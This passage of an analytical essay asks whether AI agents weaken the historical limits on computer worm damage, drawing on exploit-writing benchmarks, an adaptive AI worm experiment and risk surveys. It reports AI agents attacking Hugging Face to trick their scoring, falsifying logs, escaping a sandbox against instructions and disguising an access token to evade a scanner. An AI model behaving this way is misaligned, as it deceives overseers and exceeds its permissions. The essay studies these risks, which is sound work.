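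Attackers have also adapted to the new defences. In 2025 GitHub urged maintainers to adopt trusted publishing, in which a project's build system sends releases straight to npm, so there is no long-lasting password to steal. ChainDrop's attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the project's build system to publish malicious code. The releases carried genuine certificates, because these show which system built a package and from what source code, not whether the owner approved it.

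GitHub has since changed npm's defaults, much as Microsoft changed its own in 2004. Version 12 of npm does not run a package's install scripts unless the user approves them, which removes ChainDrop's main route. Like any patch, the change protects people only once they have upgraded. ChainDrop also planted files in its victims' projects that could start the worm when a programmer merely opened the folder.

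Since July 2026, GitHub's automatic update tool has waited until a new version is three days old before proposing it. A project that waited that long would have avoided ChainDrop's 11 original packages. Security fixes are exempt, because delaying them would give attackers three more days to exploit the flaws they fix. Quick updates protect against worms like Slammer, but they help worms that travel inside updates, as NotPetya did to enter Ukrainian companies.

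## Which of these limits capable AI agents would weaken

AI has already weakened one limit on worm damage, the shortage of people who can write powerful exploits. A worm that uses an AI model could also work around some of the coding mistakes that held earlier worms back, and the threat of prison would not deter an agent acting on its own. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, but owners still take weeks or months to install the fixes, so the risk will probably rise before most of those benefits arrive. There is little evidence so far on whether agents could overcome efforts to repair the damage.

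### Worms written with AI and agents that spread by themselves

A person could use an AI model to write an ordinary worm. The finished program would contain no AI, and like WannaCry it would carry a fixed set of exploits. A person could also release a worm that has a model to consult and works out a new attack for each machine it reaches. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates such deliberate releases from a case in which an AI agent starts copying itself to other computers on its own initiative. (Malicious text that passes from one AI agent to another, the subject of *AgentWorm* (2026), is a different problem, because it spreads through what agents read.)

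A person who releases a worm has motives and fears even if AI wrote the code. An agent acting on its own initiative may have neither, but it needs a computer that can run it. The Slammer worm fitted into 376 bytes, whereas a capable model is many gigabytes and needs expensive chips that most hacked computers lack. That obstacle is shrinking as small models improve. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports tests in which open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, broke into simple targets and copied themselves there. The leading models succeeded much more often.

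### AI models that write exploits

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported a sudden improvement in its models' ability to write exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. On the same task, the new Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained a lesser degree of control 29 more times. Halstead and Righetti describe another test, in which Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It finished the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

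Neither result amounts to an elite exploit. A Firefox exploit needs someone to open a web page, and the test left out the browser's sandbox. A kernel flaw usually gives more power to an attacker who is already running code on the machine, so a worm would need another way in. Mythos came closest with an attack on FreeBSD, an operating system similar to Linux, that gave full remote control without any user action. But Halstead and Righetti estimate that FreeBSD runs on far fewer than 10 million systems. They also point out that expert teams with very large computing budgets got these results, so the results don't show what a moderately skilled hacker could do.

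Newer models are stronger. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing. A month before the release, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can write working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

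Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, which Irregular also calls "Elite" but defines differently from GovAI.

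These abilities are also growing quickly. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

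### The test on a simulated company network

An exploit is only one step in an attack, so AISI also builds simulated company networks and lets models try to take them over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation of a small, weakly defended network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described its hardest network yet, which has stronger security and no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but the two Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

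GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12 without human help, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start, so the result doesn't mean that someone using the public version could break into a real company. Still, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took it as a reason for organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

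The test covered one network and did not measure whether an agent could spread from one organisation to the next. Worms used to be the only cheap way to attack thousands of organisations at once, but the low cost of the test suggests that an attacker might not need one. Attacking 10,000 networks separately at $50 each would cost $500,000, half the lowest price brokers pay for an elite exploit. Real attacks would cost more, because $50 was the price of the fastest run and real companies have people defending them.

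### GovAI's estimates of the added risk

Halstead and Righetti estimated how much worm damage would rise if elite exploits became easier to get. In their scenario, access to leading AI models lets a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. They assume that the models have no safeguards and that anyone can download them. The scenario involves ordinary worms, which do not adapt after release.

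The risk model multiplies ability, willingness and damage for each type of attacker. Lone professional hackers already score high on willingness (85 percent) but very low on the ability to develop elite exploits (about 0.1 percent). If AI raised that ability to 25 percent, the chance of an attack in a year would rise from almost nothing to about 21 percent.

However, a hacker with an elite exploit still has to build the rest of the worm. Halstead and Righetti's 8 percent estimate for that step cuts the 21 percent to under 2 percent. If an average attack cost $40 billion, a 21 percent chance would add about $8.5 billion a year in expected damage, and a 2 percent chance would add less than $1 billion. Their full model, which covers every type of attacker, gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The upper part of that range seems more realistic, since an AI that can write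 an elite exploit could presumably help with the easier parts of a worm.

Halstead and Righetti also asked their cybersecurity experts and superforecasters for direct estimates. The table gives the median answers for 2026. The baseline chances are the later chances divided by the increases Halstead and Righetti report.

| Estimate for 2026 | Group | No further AI progress | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits |
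|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | Experts | About 12% | 41% |
| Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The damage figures look too high. If all $67 billion came from worms that cost at least $10 billion, a 41 percent chance of one would imply about $160 billion per worm, above Halstead and Righetti's upper bound of $150 billion. The superforecasters' answers imply $220 billion. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, and some respondents may have expected several worms in one year. Rare disasters also raise the average, and both groups put the chance of $1 trillion to $10 trillion in damage at about 1 in 1,000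 even without further AI progress. But Halstead and Righetti themselves consider the baseline damage forecasts implausible, because actual damage since 2009 has averaged around $1 billion a year.

The three- to fivefold increase is more useful than the totals because it shows that both groups saw elite exploits as the main obstacle. But only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, they disagreed widely, and they answered before Mythos existed. The median forecast for when AI would reach the scenario's level ranged from 2029 to 2032, depending on the group and the round. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late.

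It is less clear how soon the open-weight assumption will hold. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to vetted organisations, and the version it released to the public, Fable, has strong cyber safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its comparison did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos had made.

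### Coding mistakes and worms that adapt

WannaCry stopped because every copy had the same kill switch, and a tenth of internet addresses were beyond Witty's reach because every copy chose addresses in the same faulty way. A single mistake is less likely to stop or limit a worm that works out each attack separately. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Copies on less powerful machines sent their queries to a model running elsewhere.

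In 15 seven-day trials, the worm found the weakness on an average of 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4. It therefore exploited 70 percent of the network. Guan and colleagues put this at 73.8 percent because they counted only the machines where the worm had already found the weakness.

Only 44 percent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. Other copies of the worm then tried again. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, five attempts per machine would take over 94 percent of machines. The worm took over a smaller share than that in a week, so some machines must have been consistently hard for it. All the copies used the same model and shared its weaknesses, such as trouble with web applications and Windows commands.

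The experiment also made the worm's task easier than it would be in a real company. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. In the main trials, the worm's model ran on a shared pool of GPUs, which may have sped up the worm. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm set up its own model on a captured GPU machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

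This AI-driven worm was also slow. It took a week to reach about 20 machines, while WannaCry infected 230,000 in seven hours. It went through five generations of copies on average, or about one every day and a half. At that speed, destroying machines would again limit a worm's spread. A copy that wiped its machine within an hour would rarely infect another one first, and wiping a GPU machine would cut off the copies that depended on its model. Faster models or delaying the destruction would weaken this limit.

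AI may not always reduce the harm from mistakes. Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that less skilled attackers would be more likely to cause enormous damage by accident, because they would target their worms badly. For example, the Morris worm was far more disruptive than its creator intended because he made an error.

### The race between exploits and patches

WannaCry appeared 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used, which gave many owners time to install it. If AI lets attackers write an exploit within a day of a patch's release, far fewer machines will be protected. Halstead and Righetti think 90 percent of patches for widely used software now reach users within two weeks to three months, although they lack good recent data. Microsoft's figures range from 90 percent of Windows 10 machines patched within a week to 80–90 percent of Windows machines patched within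 a month. The table shows how many machines would still be vulnerable if owners installed a patch at a steady rate.

| Time for 90% of machines to get the patch | Vulnerable after 1 day | After 14 days | After 59 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 72% | 1% | Almost none |
| 1 month | 93% | 34% | 1% |
| 3 months | 97% | 70% | 22% |

Installing patches faster would have been very effective against an attacker as slow as WannaCry's. It helps much less against an exploit that arrives on the first day, when most machines are still vulnerable even at the fastest rate in the table. The 31-minute Windows result suggests how short the delay before an exploit could become, although a demonstration exploit for one flaw is not a working worm.

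Small open-weight models can also exploit newly disclosed flaws. Guan and colleagues gave their worm public information about flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can read security announcements could therefore add new exploits after its release, which WannaCry could not do.

### What AI gives defenders

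The Firefox test is also evidence that AI helps defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws first, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed all of them in its next version. In two weeks of work with Mozilla, the model found 22 security flaws, 14 of them serious. Halstead and Righetti write that those 14 equaled about a fifth of all the serious flaws Mozilla had fixed in the previous year.

Defenders gain most when they find a flaw before the software's release, because then nobody has to install a patch. New software takes time to replace what people already use, since Apple and Google release a major operating system about once a year. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect this benefit to begin roughly 6 to 12 months after developers get a new AI tool.

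Defenders also gain if their AI models tend to find the same flaws as the attackers' models. Suppose an attacker needs a chain of four flaws, and developers have an independent 50% chance of finding and fixing each one. Only one chain in 16 would still work. But attackers using AI could build many chains, and they might find different flaws by using a different model or different instructions.

Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model first. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware. About 150 vetted organisations had access at first. Anthropic wanted them to fix the flaws Mythos found before other companies released equally capable models with weaker safeguards.

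Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a similar policy, in which selected defenders get an unrestricted model four months before everyone else can download it. They also asked about keeping the model closed, with safeguards against misuse. The median respondents thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm compared with immediate open release, but they disagreed about how much. Several doubted that four months was long enough. Four months is shorter than the 6 to 12 months that new software may need to start replacing old. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers, and many worried that sophisticated ones would steal the model.

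AI is already increasing the number of software flaws that get fixed. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, says major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in October 2026. These fixes remove flaws that a worm might have used, but only on machines whose owners keep up with the patches.

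The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that a company has to keep its systems running. If its own agent installs a bad fix on every machine, the company may suffer an outage like CrowdStrike's, whereas an attacker loses little when an attempt fails.

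In early November 2026, officials had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These findings are compatible because the attackers were using cheap models and known weaknesses to work faster, not new exploits. The attacks show that attackers have begun to use agents outside the laboratory, but they are not evidence that a large worm is imminent.

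Halstead and Righetti conclude that a more capable model would probably increase the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months after its release, but they leave open whether it would raise or lower the risk in the long run. If a much stronger model arrives every few months, a new period of danger could begin before software tested with the previous model has reached most users.

### Restraint and the Hugging Face break-in

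AI mainly changes what human attackers can do. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile groups' goals, but very likely to help them act faster and on a larger scale. States would still fear retaliation, and most criminals would still prefer quiet theft. But some lone hackers have always been willing to cause destruction, and better tools would remove their main obstacle.

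An agent that acts on its own initiative is a separate concern. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on exploit-writing tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The evaluation group METR sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

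METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that they did it to steal the test's solutions, The Decoder reported. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that counted as proof of success, but they didn't use them, because they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the codes. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

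The known harm was a break-in at one company, Hugging Face. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR studied the agents' behaviour, not Hugging Face's losses, but the agents were seeking information and had no apparent reason to destroy data. They were not a worm, because OpenAI had started all of them. They also ran on OpenAI's computers, so it could turn them off. A worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would take its computing power from its victims.

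The incident still weakens the case for relying on restraint. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Some also risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others. A human group of 700 would probably have included someone who feared arrest and warned the target. It is harder to say how common such behaviour is. The 700 were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI launched, but when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, a small share can be enough for a large attack.

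Hugging Face was one of several cases. Martin reported that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It also found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The package worms of 2025 and 2026 spread through the supply chain, so an agent might not need an elite exploit to do widespread damage.

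### Whether agents could outpace repair

There is less evidence from 2026 about repair than about any of the other limits. No security team was working on AISI's network or the one Guan and colleagues built, so nobody was rebuilding machines while the agent attacked. An AI agent still couldn't reach a backup on a disconnected disk, and technicians could use AI to diagnose faults and write fixes faster.

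An agent could still slow recovery in ways that past worms did not. After Slammer, an administrator could restart the server, install one patch and reconnect it safely. An adaptive worm might return through a different weakness after the first was patched. An agent could also look for online backups and delete them before doing visible damage, although NotPetya destroyed the online copies of Maersk's account system without searching for them.

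Defenders might also be unable to trust their own records of an attack. The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to alter the logs of their actions, and METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. Investigators who can't tell which machines an agent has entered may have to rebuild all of them.

If a worm depended on a large model, defenders could disable much of an outbreak inside a company by disconnecting the few machines powerful enough to run the model, as long as the remaining copies couldn't reach one elsewhere on the internet. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, only 5 of the 33 machines were set up as GPU hosts, and the copies on the others could not plan new attacks without access to a model. This defence would become less useful if capable models could run on ordinary office computers.

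## Whether the worm record is evidence that early AI failures will be bounded

The history of worms gives some reason to expect early AI failures to be small, but little reason to expect that to last. There are three ways to argue from worms to AI, each with a different assumption.

| Argument | Reasoning | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Many worms have spread and none has caused a catastrophe, so the next failure probably won't either | Future failures will resemble past worms |
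| Mechanism | A failing system can do no more harm than its abilities allow, and early AI systems have limited abilities | People know where the limits are, and failures come before the limits rise too far |
| Learning | Small failures come first and teach defenders how to prevent large ones | The harm is visible and repairable, and the lessons apply to later systems |

One of these arguments can hold while another fails. For instance, early AI failures could be small, as the mechanism argument implies, but defenders could still learn too little from them to prevent a later disaster.

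### Seventeen worms and no catastrophe

We can put a number on the frequency argument by assuming that the damage from every large worm, including the next one, comes from the same probability distribution. After $n$ worms, the next one then has a 1 in $n + 1$ chance of being the worst yet. After the 17 worms in Johansmeyer's first dataset, that chance is about 6 percent.

How far a new worm would exceed the old record depends on how common very large losses are. Halstead and Righetti expect worm damage to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few huge events account for most of the total, because worms spread exponentially. A common model for this is a power law, in which the chance of damage above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$. A smaller exponent $a$ makes huge losses more likely. The chance that the next worm does more than $k$ times as much damage as the worst so far is then

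$$P = \frac{k^{-a}}{n+1}$$

The table gives this chance for a tenfold jump. The last column counts only the four worms that damaged data.

| Exponent $a$ | After 17 large worms | After 4 data-damaging worms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Johansmeyer found only a single estimate, or several identical ones, for 10 of the 24 events in his later list, and such data aren't enough to determine an exponent. The formula uses the number of past worms, not their cost, so exaggerated estimates don't change the percentages. But they do change the size of a tenfold jump, which would be $100 billion if the record is NotPetya's $10 billion and $730 billion if it is SoBig's $73 billion.

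The choice matters less for OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. With an exponent of 1, the next data-damaging worm has a 1 percent chance of doing at least $200 billion in damage, 20 times as much as NotPetya. The chance is 2 percent if the estimate starts from SoBig and uses all 17 worms.

These are chances per worm, and large worms are now rare. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion, a rate of about 13 percent a year. A 2 percent chance per worm then comes to about 1 in 400 per year. Adding thousands of smaller worms to the count would lower the chance per worm but hardly change the chance per year, because it would also raise the number of worms counted per year.

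The power law probably overstates the most extreme losses, since a worm eventually runs out of computers to infect. Halstead and Righetti's rough upper bound of $150 billion would rule out a $200 billion worm, but that bound is a judgment, not a firm limit.

A simple model of an outbreak shows where the exponent might come from. Suppose infections double every $d$ hours, and defenders stop half of the outbreaks still running every $h$ hours. The final sizes then follow a power law with

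$$a = \frac{d}{h}$$

The exponent therefore measures how quickly defenders respond compared with how quickly the worm grows. If both times are one hour, $a$ is 1. If later worms doubled twice as fast and defenders responded no faster, $a$ would fall to 0.5, and the chance that the next worm did ten times as much damage as the worst of 17 slower ones would rise from 0.6 percent to about 7 percent. The true increase would probably be smaller, because real outbreaks slow down as they run out of targets and damage grows more slowly than infections. But a long record of slower worms could still be quite misleading about faster ones.

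### The odds of a trillion-dollar worm

Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters to assign probabilities to ranges of total damage from data-damaging worms in 2026, assuming no further AI progress. The median expert gave a 0.095 percent chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1 percent. The medians for damage between $100 million and $1 billion were 20 and 35 percent, respectively.

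A chance of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1 percent over a decade. If such a disaster cost $5 trillion, that chance would add $5 billion to the expected damage for the year, a third of the experts' median total and half of the superforecasters'. Much of their expected damage would therefore come from an event far larger than any worm so far.

The power law puts the chance of a trillion-dollar worm at about 1 in 4,000 a year, lower than the survey's figure, assuming an exponent of 1, a rate of 13 percent a year and NotPetya as the most damaging worm so far. Matching the survey would take an exponent of roughly 0.7. The survey answers therefore don't contradict the historical record, but they imply a heavier tail.

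Neither estimate is strong evidence. The survey was small, and the past 28 years can't show that 1 in 1,000 was a better answer than 1 in 10,000. The question also assumed that AI would stop improving, so the answers are a baseline and not a forecast for a world with capable AI agents.

### When the next failure is unlike the last

The formula treats all these worms as interchangeable, but both the attackers and the victims have changed since the early ones. Lone hackers probably released most of the large worms before 2005, whereas states released the two in 2017. More businesses and hospitals now depend on computers, so the same number of infections could cause larger knock-on losses. Better defences reduce losses, but these changes don't necessarily cancel out.

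There are also fewer past cases as the comparison with early AI failures gets closer. Of the 17 large worms, four damaged data and two appeared after 2008. None was an AI agent that spread around the world on its own initiative, so the formula can't be applied to such agents because there is no past record to exceed.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to probability estimates of AI risk in general. It argues that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and they call catastrophe from a misaligned AI a speculative risk. They mention Windows worms only as an example of what can go wrong when everyone uses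 the same software. They base their optimism on how people adopt and control technology, not on a count of past disasters.

### Limits set by a system's abilities

The mechanism argument doesn't depend on a long record. A worm's abilities were fixed when its author released it. WannaCry could not remove its own kill switch, and Witty could not correct the fault that kept it from reaching a tenth of the internet. Current AI systems also have limits, which restrict what they can do by accident.

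Even simple worms have reached many computers, however. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks to write and infected about 50 million computers. A simple program can do great harm if many machines share a weakness, because it can keep copying itself. So even a fairly weak AI agent with access to a widely used system could cause widespread damage.

People also need to know a system's limits before they can rely on them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose limits surprised its developers, who had built it to work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on an internal Slack channel, but the contest rules required posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox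 that blocked outside access, found one and posted its results publicly.

Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI attributes the difference to persistence, which its existing tests for shorter tasks had not captured. The company quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The disclosure seems to have done no harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

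Even accurate limits on harm would be temporary. Suppose the most harm an agent could do started at $10 billion and doubled every 4.7 months, which is AISI's estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete. It would pass $1 trillion in about two years and seven months. If large data-damaging worms remained as rare as they have been since 2009, there would be a 70 percent chance of none in that time. Harm may grow much more slowly than task length, and smaller incidents would be more common. Still, a large but survivable disaster would not necessarily come before a worse one.

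Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reason to expect failures while the stakes are low. They argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it more power.

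This is plausible for systems that need permission, although testing can fail. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One input in those tests was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which gave away the answer.

Worms, however, broke into systems without needing anyone's permission, as did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore limits accidents in ordinary use much more than it limits break-ins.

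### Learning from worms

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay also uses worms as a precedent for learning from harm. Worms did billions of dollars in damage, they write, and companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, automating their testing and getting better at patching. Society did not respond by restricting access to computers or the internet. They call this kind of defence resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They want governments to invest in it for AI and not to rely on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, which they think would gain a few months at most.

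Halstead and Righetti briefly make a similar point. One factor they list as favouring defence in the long run is "warning shots", major attacks that push defenders to improve security. Their example is the fall in the number of worms after 2005.

The dates support both accounts, but they also show how slowly defenders learned. Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default in 2004, 16 years after the Morris worm and five years after Melissa. There had been 13 large worms by the end of that year.

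Defenders could take so long without a catastrophe mainly because most worm authors had not tried to destroy data. The learning argument therefore holds only if early AI failures are mild for some reason other than good defences, at least until defenders have learned enough to limit the damage.

Defenders also have to learn faster than attackers improve. Suppose that after each incident defenders make changes that would cut the losses from a repeat by 40 percent, but attackers improve enough to double them. Losses would then grow by 20 percent from each incident to the next, even though defenders had learned something every time.

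Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had a huge advantage for a short time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think government action might have reduced the harm, and that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. They are particularly worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, many of which have weak defences. A software company can learn from one incident and protect millions of customers with an update, but a small hospital may not have the staff or money to act on what it learns.

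Their other precedent is automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. These tools have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them well because they know their own systems best. This is good evidence about finding flaws, but weaker evidence about AI models that can also write exploits, an ability that Halstead and Righetti count as an advantage for attackers.

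Later attacks can also exploit what defenders have learned, as NotPetya and the npm worms exploited the habit of installing updates quickly.

Finally, people can learn only from harm they can see and explain. Most large worms were easy to notice. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually find out whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media recommendations do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Worms are a good precedent only for the uses that resemble transport.

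### Learning through gradual release

AI companies can try to learn on purpose by releasing systems in stages. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains why the company favours this. OpenAI once thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that could do most of the work people do, would arrive in a single sudden step. On that view, developers can only practise for that step, and should treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for this reason.

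OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use and misuse the current one. Releasing each system also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

The statement warns that the more power a misaligned AI has, the greater the possible consequences, and that some failures could be irrecoverable. It does not mention worms or promise that failures will stay small. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings or limit it to trusted users.

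The 2026 case of the long-running model is an example of this. In another incident, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token to look for other systems' solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when needed, so that the scanner would not detect it. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that examined whole sequences of actions.

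OpenAI then recreated a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

This is a real example of learning from bounded failures, although OpenAI was assessing its own work. It went well because few people had access, the company was watching, and it could switch the model off. Nobody could have paused Slammer, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. The lessons also didn't spread far within OpenAI. The company published its account on 20 July 2026, nine days after agents in one of its evaluations started attacking Hugging Face.

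### The argument that there may be no second try

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this kind of learning will fail when it matters most. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that an AI disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, because an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it in time.

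They therefore agree with the mechanism argument that the failures of weak systems would be survivable, but they deny that surviving them makes the later danger smaller.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives the fullest version of this argument. His examples include space probes and a war, but not worms. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars, and the update accidentally overwrote the software that aimed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

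The Mars Observer probe failed even though NASA had flown earlier probes, tested equipment on the ground and understood the physics very well. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour leaked and built up during 11 months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

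Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after the First World War. French planners had learned from that war, but they thought an army would take at least three days to cross the Ardennes forest, and probably a week. In 1940 the Germans got through before the French could respond, and France could not go back and try a different plan.

Yudkowsky accepts that earlier experience helps, and writes that the Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without it. But he argues that it may not help enough, because people can learn safely only from systems too weak to kill them. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten, which a dishonest person has good reason to return.

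Worms have sometimes damaged the means of repair, as the Viking update did. The Morris worm clogged the network that people needed to share fixes, and NotPetya wiped Maersk's online copies of its account system. But in both cases people still had other ways to communicate, working computers elsewhere and time to use them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent any further attempts, and no worm has come close to that. We can't infer from this record how likely such a failure is for an AI system, because none of these worms could have caused one.

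### How much carries over to stronger systems

Gradual progress doesn't settle this dispute. A comment on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes an early period, when people can observe failures and learn from them, and a later one, when "failure kills the observer". AI could move from the first period to the second in small steps, but the lessons from the first would still have to work in the second. This is a good reply to the idea that continuous progress is enough to make iterative deployment safe, though it doesn't show that the lessons would fail.

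Other researchers expect many of the lessons to carry over. In replies to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, quoted in the comments on *Irretrievability*, Paul Christiano argues that experiments and trial and error will teach people a lot about controlling AI. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers a chance to study the problem. Joe Carlsmith points out that people might catch AI systems trying to seize power and learn from that.

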